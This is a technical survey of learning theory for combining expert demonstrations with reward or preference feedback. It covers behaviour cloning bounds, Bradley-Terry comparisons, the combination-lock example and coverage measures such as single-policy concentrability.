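# Combining Expert Demonstrations with Reward or Preference Feedback: What the Theory Shows

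## Learning from demonstrations, rewards and comparisons

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a program to make a series of decisions. In imitation learning, the program learns to copy recorded examples of an expert's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives feedback on the results, either a numerical reward or a judgement that one attempt was better than another. Researchers in robotics and game playing have long combined the two, and developers of large language models (the programs that generate text for chatbots) now do so routinely. For example, the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on examples of chat, code, mathematics and reasoning, then running three stages of reinforcement learning almost entirely on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. A fourth stage covered style and general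 conversation.

Theorists who study how to combine demonstrations with rewards or comparisons try to calculate how many trials a given set of recorded demonstrations saves, and under what conditions.

### States, actions and the horizon

Theorists usually describe the task as an episodic Markov decision process. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and $H$ is the horizon. At step $h$ the learner sees a state $s_h$, picks one of $A$ actions $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h$. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns, at each step and in each state, a probability to every action. Its value is the total reward it collects on average:

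$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right]$$

The learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to discover them by acting. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) scales rewards so that each episode's total lies between 0 and 1. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy's value is its probability of success.

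When $H = 1$, the process is a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context, takes one action, and receives one reward. The episode then ends, so the action cannot affect later states. When $H > 1$, the learner must work out which of its actions made an episode go well, but it also observes the intermediate states, which help.

Text generation fits both descriptions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, model it token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, treat text generation as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as a single action.

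The bandit and token views describe the same language model, but the first has a very large set of actions and the second a very large set of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and in the bandit view each is a separate action. In the token view there are only 50,000 actions at each step, but every possible prefix is a separate state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit view is that the learner need not explore the dynamics, because the result of appending a token is already known.

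Practice mixes the bandit and token-level views. Rafailov and colleagues note that the classical training pipeline learns a reward for whole responses, as in a bandit, and then optimises the model token by token, with the score arriving at the last token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both conventions as current. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) instead defines the reward on individual tokens. The choice of view matters when reading a bound that grows with $H$. In the bandit view $H$ is 1, but the difficulty reappears in the number of actions, because each possible response is a separate action.

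### What each signal leaves unknown

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, or a prompt and response, that an expert produced. It usually doesn't include rewards. Papers make different assumptions about how good the expert is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow the expert to be any policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) requires an expert whose value is within a small margin of the best possible, and Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume the expert is the best policy. This matters because a learner that faithfully copies a mediocre expert will also be mediocre, and it cannot detect this without scores.

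Even unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert leave most of the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible under each kind of data. The reward is almost unconstrained in states the expert never visits, provided it doesn't make leaving the expert's path better than staying on it. For example, someone who watches a driver always take the motorway cannot tell whether the country road is dangerous or only two minutes slower.

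Rewards have a different limitation. They score only what the learner did, so it has to explore to find out about the alternatives. Skalse and colleagues show that the total rewards for whole episodes determine the reward at each step only up to shifts between steps that cancel out over the episode, and up to the reward of transitions that no episode can reach. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change the value of any policy.

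Comparisons tell the learner which of two trajectories or responses someone preferred. Nearly all the theory models them with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in total reward $R$ into a probability:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two trajectories with equal rewards each win half of the comparisons between them. The better trajectory wins 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Adding 100 to both rewards does not change these percentages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that for language models, comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. That constant does not affect which policy is best.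 But as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, a reward model trained this way does not measure quality on an absolute scale, since two terrible answers can produce the same label as two excellent ones.

Skalse and colleagues show that a judge who sometimes errs can reveal more than one who never does. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories. If the judge errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the comparisons also reveal how far apart the trajectories are, because close calls produce more disagreement. These distances matter when outcomes depend on chance. For example, knowing that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z does not tell us whether getting Y for certain is better than an even gamble between X and Z. However, the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real annotators may not err in this way.

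Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together narrow down the reward further than either alone, provided that neither already contains the other's information. Demonstrations from an optimal expert fail this condition when combined with unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole episodes. A learner could compute the optimal policies from those comparisons and the environment's dynamics, and with them everything that a record of optimal behaviour contains. So in the limit the demonstrations add nothing about the reward. Any benefit must come from reducing the amount of feedback or exploration the learner needs, which an analysis with infinite data cannot measure.

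### Copying, and two ways of counting the cost

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to them by maximum likelihood. From $N$ recorded episodes, it picks from some class $\Pi$ the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_h\big(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\big)$$

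For a language model, behavior cloning is supervised fine-tuning. When there are few states and actions, the cloned policy plays each action with the same frequency as the expert did in that state. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses a smoothed version that adds one imaginary observation of every action. If the expert visited a state $N(s)$ times and chose action $a$ on $N(s,a)$ of those visits, the cloned policy plays $a$ with probability $(N(s,a)+1)/(N(s)+A)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. No action then has probability zero, and the policy plays uniformly at random in states the expert never visited. Cloning needs no reward or exploration, which Foster and colleagues count among its main advantages. Its error depends on the number of demonstrations, the richness of the policy class and, in some cases, the horizon.

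For learning by trial there are two standard measures of cost. Regret adds up the reward lost over all $T$ rounds of learning, relative to the best policy $\pi^\star$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi_t)\big]$$

Sample complexity ignores losses along the way and asks only how long it takes to find a good policy. It is the smallest number of episodes $n$ (or of labels, when labels are the scarce item) after which the learner's final policy $\hat\pi_n$ satisfies, with high probability,

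$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi_n) \le \varepsilon$$

Regret is the right measure for a surgeon in training, since every bad operation counts. Sample complexity makes more sense for a simulated robot that can crash a thousand times without harm. The two measures are linked, because if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per episode falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

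Papers use the term "regret" differently. When the feedback is a comparison, the learner plays two policies per round, and Macuglia and colleagues count the average of the two losses. Foster and colleagues use "regret" for the shortfall relative to the expert, which equals the shortfall relative to the best policy only if the expert is optimal.

### The combination lock

The combination lock, a standard toy problem, shows why demonstrations might be very useful. It has $H$ steps and $A$ actions per step. At each step, one action is correct and moves the learner forward, and any other leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward, 1, comes after $H$ correct actions in a row. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) explains that the name comes from the need to choose correctly at every step. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*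 (2018) argues for drawing the correct action at random for each state, because only then does a neural network face the full exponential difficulty. If the correct action is always "go right", a network can learn the pattern.

Uniformly random play opens the lock with probability $A^{-H}$, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for four actions and ten steps. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes the same obstacle in a real video game, where random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The paper addresses this by using a single recording of successful play.

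In the lock, one successful demonstration contains all ten right actions, so a learner that repeats them succeeds at the first attempt. Plain maximum likelihood does this because it puts all its probability on the demonstrated action at each step. The smoothed estimate described above gives that action a probability of only 0.4 after one demonstration, so a learner that uses it opens the lock about once in 9,500 attempts. After 100 demonstrations, that learner succeeds about 75% of the time.

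The million-to-one saving is measured against random play, which is a weak baseline. If the learner can recognise a dead end and remember which action led there, each failed episode rules out one wrong action at one step. The lock has only 30 wrong actions, so the learner opens it by the 31st episode at the latest. This method relies on knowing how the lock works, but general-purpose methods also avoid needing exponentially many episodes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* analyses UCB-VI, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried, and proves that its regret grows only polynomially in $H$, $A$ and the number of states $S$. The best achievable worst-case regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$. For the ten-step lock, which has 12 states, this rate implies roughly 48,000 episodes to come within 0.1 of the best value,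 ignoring constants and logarithms.

The saving also depends on what the learner can see. If a wrong action doesn't lead to a visible dead end, and the learner finds out only at the end of the episode whether the lock opened, it can do no better than try the sequences one by one.

| Learner (four actions per step) | Episodes to first success, $H=10$ | Episodes to first success, $H=20$ |
|---|---|---|
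| Uniform random play | about 1.05 million on average | about 1.1 trillion on average |
| Tries each sequence once, sees only the final result | about 524,000 on average | about 550 billion on average |
| Eliminates wrong actions, sees dead ends | at most 31 | at most 61 |
| Repeats one successful demonstration | 1 | 1 |

Text generation resembles the second row more than the third, because nothing marks a prefix that contains a fatal mistake as a dead end. A token-level lock of this sort with ten steps has about 1.4 million states, one for every partial sequence, so a guarantee that is polynomial in $S$ helps little. A language model can avoid blind search only to the extent that it generalises from one prefix to another or already gives good responses a reasonable probability, a condition theorists call coverage.

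Comparisons do not solve the random learner's problem either. Two random attempts at the ten-step lock almost always both fail, and the label is then a coin toss. Only about one pair in 500,000 contains a success, and even then the label is wrong 27% of the time because the reward gap is 1.

In the lock, feedback adds nothing to a perfect demonstration, but it helps when the expert makes mistakes. An expert who picks the right action 90% of the time at each step, independently, opens the lock in 35% of attempts. So does an exact clone, however many recordings it learned from. But a learner that starts from the clone and also sees rewards needs about three episodes, on average, to succeed, and that one success shows it the whole combination. The demonstrations raise the chance of success in each attempt from one in a million to about one in three, and the reward identifies the successful attempt.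 A learner with no feedback could do as well by always playing the expert's most frequent action at each step, but only because these mistakes are rare and scattered. If the expert usually chose the wrong action at step seven, that learner would copy the mistake.

The lock therefore raises two questions about any method that combines the signals. How much does the expert's record reduce what the learner must find out by trial, and does the feedback add anything to copying? Few experiments measure the two contributions separately. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers usually report the gains of the whole pipeline, or of reinforcement learning over the untuned model. In its own experiment, training on demonstrations alone brought the model close to the benchmark's maximum score, leaving reinforcement learning little to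 improve. The entire study cost under ten dollars in computing, so it is best read as an example of what can happen. On the theoretical side, Macuglia and colleagues were still complaining in 2025 that existing work analysed imitation and preference learning in isolation. A theorem that favours the combination should show that it beats both a learner that explores competently without an expert and the cloned policy without further training.

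## What it means for data or a policy to cover good behaviour

Coverage measures how much of a good policy's behaviour a learner can find in its data, or can expect to produce by sampling from a policy it already has. Theorists use the word for several quantities, and the same dataset can have the best possible value of one and an infinitely bad value of another.

### Coverage by a dataset

The standard definitions start from occupancy. For a policy $\pi$, the occupancy $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and plays action $a$ at step $h$. Let $d_h^{D}(s,a)$ be the same probability under the process that produced the dataset. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, define single-policy concentrability as the largest ratio between the two for the best policy:

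$$C^\star = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{d_h^{D}(s,a)}$$

If $C^\star = 5$, every state-action pair that the best policy visits appears in the data at least a fifth as often. If the best policy visits a pair that never appears in the data, $C^\star$ is infinite. The smallest possible value is 1, which means the data follow the best policy exactly. $C^\star$ describes the process that generates the data, so collecting more episodes in the same way leaves it unchanged.

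All-policy concentrability takes a further maximum over every policy in the class $\Pi$ that the learner considers:

$$C_{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{D}(s,a)}$$

This is a much stronger condition. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data must adequately cover all state-action pairs, including those that no sensible policy would visit. Sometimes no dataset can do this. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. Text generation has this structure. The tree has $A^H$ possible final moves, and the data's probabilities for them add up to 1, so at least one has a probability of $A^{-H}$ or less. $C_{\text{all}}$ is therefore at least $A^H$, however the data is collected.

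### Right states, right actions

The occupancy of a pair is the probability of reaching the state times the probability of playing the action there. The ratio therefore splits into two factors, where $\pi^D$ is the policy that produced the data:

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{d_h^{D}(s,a)} = \underbrace{\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s)}{d_h^{D}(s)}}_{\text{states}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^\star_h(a \mid s)}{\pi^{D}_h(a \mid s)}}_{\text{actions}}$$

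Either factor can be large while the other is small. Suppose a dataset contains many attempts at the ten-step combination lock, and every attempt gets the first nine actions right and the tenth wrong. They are all in the right state at each step, so the state ratio is always 1. But none of them takes the right action at step ten, so the action ratio there is infinite, and so is $C^\star$.

A policy that plays a wrong action at step one but would play the right one in every later state on the path has an action ratio of 1 from step two onwards. However, it never reaches those states, so data collected by running it contain only failures. More commonly, a policy does reach the later states, but rarely. For example, a policy that plays the right action half the time in every state has an action ratio of only 2, but it reaches the tenth step in one episode out of 512 because the probabilities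 multiply across steps. Demonstrator action coverage requires a policy to play every action with at least a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the expert's probability, so it limits only the action ratio.

$C^\star$ is infinite whether a dataset lacks one of the best policy's actions or all of them. Li and colleagues define a partial version, $C^\star(\sigma)$, which leaves out the worst-covered pairs, up to a fraction $\sigma$ of the best policy's visits averaged over the steps. For the recordings that go wrong at step ten, $C^\star(0.1) = 1$, because that step accounts for a tenth of the visits. The whole reward depends on that step, so the figure would mislead anyone who had only the recordings. It is informative for a learner that can still experiment, because that learner has only one action left to discover.

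### The ratios on the lock

The table gives both ratios for the ten-step lock with four actions per step and a single dead-end state, assuming every policy acts at random once in the dead end.

| How the data arise | $C^\star$ | $C_{\text{all}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 1 | infinite |
| Expert who is right 90% of the time at each step | 2.9 | 77 |
| Uniformly random play | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
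| Equal numbers of every possible state-action pair at each step | 8 | 8 |
| Half the episodes from the perfect expert, half from random play | 2 | 2,097,152 |
| At each step, a coin toss between the expert's action and a random one | 110 | 550 |

"Uniform data" could mean either the third row or the fourth, which differ greatly. Random play is uniform over actions, but it almost never gets deep into the lock. To collect data that are uniform over state-action pairs, someone has to place the learner on the correct path at every depth, for instance with a simulator that can start in any state. Each step after the first then has eight possible pairs (two states, on the path or in the dead end, with four actions each), so each pair has probability one eighth.

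How expert and random play are mixed also matters. When the expert plays half of the episodes, half of the data follow the best policy, so $C^\star$ is 2 (very slightly less, because random play occasionally succeeds). But the expert never takes a wrong action, so only the random half has data on late mistakes, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is twice as high as for random play alone. Tossing a coin at every step to choose between the expert and random play gives far fewer complete successes, about one episode in 110, but many more examples of a wrong action deep in the lock.

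The expert who sometimes errs has a worse $C^\star$ than the perfect one but a finite $C_{\text{all}}$, because the mistakes provide data on what happens off the perfect expert's path.

### Coverage by a policy that the learner can sample from

A learner that starts from a trained language model has a policy as well as a dataset. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the coverage of such a starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by a density ratio over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$:

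$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the policy that best balances reward and closeness to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Informally, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of responses one must draw from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to get a high reward by chance. The same formula applies to a single decision, with a state in place of the prompt and an action in place of the response.

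The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so it can be large even when each token ratio is close to 1. If $\pi^\star$ raises the probability of each token in a 100-token response by a factor of 1.01, the ratio for the response is about 2.7. With a factor of 1.1, it is about 13,800. Jiang and Xie point out that the product stays bounded only if the ratio at each step exceeds 1 by at most order $1/H$.

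In many tasks, a learner can avoid this multiplication. Jiang and Xie describe an environment with two actions and a single state, to which every action returns. If the data come from random play and the target policy always plays the first action, the ratio for a whole ten-step sequence is 1,024. The ratio for state-action pairs is only 2, because every sequence passes through the same state and the learner can pool data from all visits to it. In text generation, no prefix recurs within a response, so the learner has no repeat visits to pool. The pair ratio at the last token then equals the ratio for the whole response, and $C^\star$ and $C_{\text{cov}}$ are equal if the data are sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A language model can do better only by treating different prefixes as similar.

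### What near-perfect coverage leaves out

Demonstrations from a near-optimal expert usually have a $C^\star$ close to 1. For example, an expert who opens the lock in 95% of attempts has a $C^\star$ of about 1.05. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, place such data at one end of a spectrum, with uniform coverage at the other. However, if an expert always takes one of two equally fast roads, the ratio for a policy that takes the other road is infinite, even though the expert is optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their analysis works for any comparison policy, so one can compare the data with the expert's own policy, for which the ratio is exactly 1.

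That value gives no information about actions the expert did not take. In *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), the recorded policy always chooses option 3, which is the best option in the environment where it was recorded, so the data cover that environment's best policy perfectly. The learner then has to act in a slightly different environment where option 1 is best, and the data contain no information about options 1 and 2. Its regret over $K$ rounds still grows like $\sqrt{K}$, however many recordings it has.

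Even when the environment stays the same, coverage that is sufficient to return a near-optimal policy is not sufficient to verify that the policy is near-optimal, as Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) prove in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that copies the driver on the motorway may well have the fastest route, but confirming this requires some information about the country road.

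If the data include rewards, a cautious learner can use single-policy coverage well. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.7 and appears 1,000 times in the data, while option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and appears once. If that one trial gave a reward of 1, a learner that picks the highest observed average picks B and loses 0.4 per round on average. Jiang and Xie explain a remedy called pessimism, in which the learner picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound. With 95% intervals, that bound is about 0.66 for A and below zero for B. The learner's loss then depends only on how uncertain it is about the best option, so it doesn't need good data on all the others. Pure demonstrations have no reward labels, so this remedy can't be used with them.

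Comparisons could supply the missing information, but only if they include worse behaviour. All successful runs of the lock are identical, so 10,000 comparisons between them would teach the learner nothing. Repeated comparisons between a success and a failure would show how much better the success is. Similarly, a reward model fitted only to pairs of excellent answers may give a terrible answer almost any score, and a policy trained to maximise that score may produce the terrible answer.

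Preference learning needs its own coverage assumption because, as *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out, the responses that people compare come from some sampling model and not from the ideal policy the learner is trying to find. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, need global coverage, while reinforcement learning methods that draw fresh responses during training can work with a starting policy that covers only the policies close to it.

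### Worst-case and average ratios

All the ratios so far are maxima, so one rare response can determine them. Suppose the target policy gives a certain response 1% of the time and the reference policy gives it 0.01% of the time, and that the two otherwise agree in their relative preferences. The worst-case ratio is 100. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an average over the target policy's own responses instead:

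$$C_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In the example this is about 2. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead reports how often the ratio is large. Its coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the target is at least $N$ times more likely under the target than under the model.

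The average ratio also limits how well a learner can do with an imperfect reward model. Huang and colleagues measure the model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on responses from the reference policy. They prove that for any method of choosing a response, there are cases where the loss is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}\,\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the average ratio is 16, this lower bound is 0.1. The reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's usual responses and still be wrong about the rarer ones that the target policy prefers.

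Neither the maximum nor the average takes account of generalisation, where data on one action reveal something about another. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use a measure that does. For a class $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate reward functions and a single context, it is

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^\star}\left[\,\sup_{g,g' \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\big(g(a) - g'(a)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g(b) - g'(b))^2\big]}\right]$$

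The fraction is large if two candidate reward functions can nearly match on the data and still differ on an action that the target policy takes. The target policy here maximises reward minus $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The KL term, called the forward KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's actions. It grows when $\pi$ gives low probability to actions that the reference policy takes.

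Zhao and colleagues construct two bandits to show that neither $D^2$ nor the worst-case ratio bounds the other. One has three actions, and the third action's reward is always the sum of the other two. If the reference policy plays the third action once in 1,000 draws and $\eta = 2$, the target plays it about half the time, so the worst-case ratio is about 500. Averaging the ratio lowers it only to about 250. But $D^2$ is at most 16, because the learner can estimate the third reward by adding the other two, which it sees constantly.

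The other bandit has 101 actions, and the reward of one gives no information about the rewards of the others. The reference policy plays one action half the time and each of the others with probability 1/200. Fifty of these rare actions have reward 1, and all other actions have reward 0. With $\eta = 2$, the target policy spreads most of its probability over the fifty good actions, so no single ratio exceeds 2.7. $D^2$ is about 158, because the learner has to estimate each rare action's reward from a small share of the data. Part of the gap between the two measures comes from their different scales. If the reference policy were identical to the target, the worst-case ratio would be 1, but $D^2$ would still be 101, the number of separate rewards to learn.

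## How far imitation alone gets

A method that combines demonstrations with feedback should outperform behavioral cloning on the same demonstrations. Theorists judge the cloned policy by how far its value falls below the expert's, $V(\pi^E) - V(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}})$, and ask how fast this gap shrinks as the number of demonstrations $N$ grows.

### Unseen states and the squared horizon

For tasks with $S$ states, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that

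$$V(\pi^E) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}})\big] \lesssim \frac{S H^2 \log N}{N}$$

The expectation is over the random draw of demonstrations. The reward is at most 1 per step, so the total reward in an episode is at most $H$. In states without data, the cloned policy picks actions at random. The bound holds even if the expert randomises, and it loses the logarithmic factor if the expert is deterministic.

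The $H^2$ comes from states that the demonstrations missed. If the expert visits a state with probability $p$ at some step, all $N$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore adds $p(1-p)^N$, which is at most about $0.37/N$, to the chance that the clone has no data at that step. Over $S$ states and $H$ steps, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state during an episode is of order $SH/N$. A wrong guess there can ruin the rest of the episode and lose up to $H$ in reward. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives $SH^2/N$. Researchers call this compounding error.

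In the worst case, no other imitation method can improve on cloning by more than the logarithmic factor. Rajaraman and colleagues use a hard example that resembles the combination lock, except that each correct action leads to a freshly drawn state. All but one of the useful states are rare, with probability $1/(N+1)$ each, so $N$ demonstrations miss any given rare state about 37% of the time. With 100 rare states, two actions and 10,000 demonstrations, the clone errs at about 0.18% of the steps it reaches. If each correct action earns 1, the clone loses an average of 0.38 in a 20-step episode and 1.5 in a 40-step episode, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss.

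The lower bound also covers a learner that can ask the expert for advice during $N$ episodes of its own, because a learner that has hit the dead end learns nothing more in that episode. But when the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the rate to $SH^{3/2}/N$ without any rewards. So when a combined method beats cloning, some of the gain may come from learning how the environment works rather than from the feedback.

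### When the horizon drops out

Foster and colleagues analyse cloning for any finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the expert. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^E) - V(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}}) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon does not appear. Older analyses counted wrong actions per step, and an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can cost up to $H^2\epsilon$. Foster and colleagues instead count episodes with at least one disagreement between clone and expert. Until the first disagreement the two follow the same path, so the probability of ever disagreeing is the same whichever of them is acting. An episode without a disagreement costs nothing, and one with a disagreement costs at most $R$. Maximum likelihood controls this probability directly because it fits the distribution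 of whole episodes.

The horizon $H$ can still enter through $R$ or $\log|\Pi|$. If the policy uses the same rule at every step, there are $A^S$ deterministic policies and $\log|\Pi| = S\log A$. If it uses a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $H$ times larger.

| Deterministic expert | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | $S\log A / N$ | $HS\log A / N$ |
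| Reward up to 1 per step | $HS\log A / N$ | $H^2S\log A / N$ |

Rajaraman and colleagues study the case in the bottom right of the table, so the two results agree up to logarithmic factors. A language model applies the same weights to every token, so it is closer to the left column.

This only works if the policy class contains the expert. If even the best policy in the class errs at a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, a loss of order $RH\epsilon$ can remain however many demonstrations there are. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the clone's loss did not grow with episode length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the expert's total stayed fixed. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and a measure of the expert network's complexity rose with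 length.

### Experts who randomise

For an expert who may randomise, the bound has an extra term:

$$V(\pi^E) - V(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{R \log N \cdot \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect value. It is the expected sum, over the episode, of the squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the expert's average value in that state, and it is at most $R^2$. It is zero for a deterministic expert and for one who randomises only among equally good actions, so it is zero for every optimal expert. The slow $1/\sqrt N$ term therefore appears only when the expert randomises among actions of different value.

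This seems to contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, whose $1/N$ rate applies to all stochastic experts. Foster and colleagues prove that for any imitation method there is a stochastic expert for whom the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/N}$ with probability at least 1/8. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a matching lower bound of order $H/\sqrt N$ in its own setting. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the $1/N$ rate as an artefact of small, finite state spaces.

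Both theorems are correct. The $1/N$ rate applies to the average gap over all the datasets the expert might have produced, while the $1/\sqrt N$ rate applies to the gap that a single dataset can leave. Suppose there is one state with two actions, A earning 1 and B earning 0. The expert chooses between them with a fair coin, so its value is 0.5. A clone trained on 100 demonstrations plays A as often as A appears in them. On average that is half the time, so the average gap is zero. But in about 18% of datasets A appears 45 times or fewer, and the clone falls short of the expert by at least 0.05. In another 18% it beats the expert by at least 0.05, and these shortfalls and gains cancel in the average. The typical error shrinks only tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, when the number of demonstrations grows a hundredfold to 10,000.

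A deterministic expert creates no such sampling noise, because a single visit to a state shows the expert's action there. This lets Rajaraman and colleagues prove a $1/N$ rate with high probability. High-probability results are the relevant ones for someone who trains one model on one dataset, so the benchmark for a stochastic, suboptimal expert is $1/\sqrt N$.

More sophisticated methods than cloning cannot avoid the slow rate either. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider two answers, only one of them correct, and a demonstrator who gives the correct one with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, a learner must identify which answer the demonstrator favours. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the split is 52 to 48, and identifying the favourite with 95% confidence takes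 about 1,700 demonstrations. In general, the number needed is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the learner may return both answers and is scored on the better one, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations are enough, but someone then has to pick the better answer, which is a form of feedback.

### The expert's value as a ceiling

All of these bounds compare the clone with the expert. Its loss relative to the best policy has two parts:

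$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}}) = \big[V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi^E)\big] + \big[V(\pi^E) - V(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}})\big]$$

More demonstrations shrink only the second part. A clone can beat its expert by luck, as in the coin-toss example, but no method can guarantee this without further information. Suppose an expert plays A 70% of the time and B 30%, and only one of the two earns a reward. A learner that always plays A gains 0.3 over the expert if A is the good action and loses 0.3 if B is. The demonstrations look the same either way, and only a 70/30 mixture matches the expert in both cases. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) also conclude from the tabular bounds that, without reward information, no method can in general be expected to do better than cloning.

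A designer can get past the ceiling by assuming, as in the lock example, that the expert's mistakes are rarer than correct choices, but cannot confirm that assumption from the demonstrations.

### When many answers are correct

The guarantees for cloning hold only if the policy class contains the expert's exact behaviour. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes imitation as essentially equivalent, in the worst case, to learning the expert's distribution over whole episodes. Learning that distribution is demanding for a mathematics problem with millions of valid solutions, and the learner needs only one of them.

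*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as a single action and assumes instead that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal{R}$. The demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. If every answer to every question were correct, for instance, a learner could succeed with no data, but with infinitely many questions it could never learn a particular demonstrator's habits.

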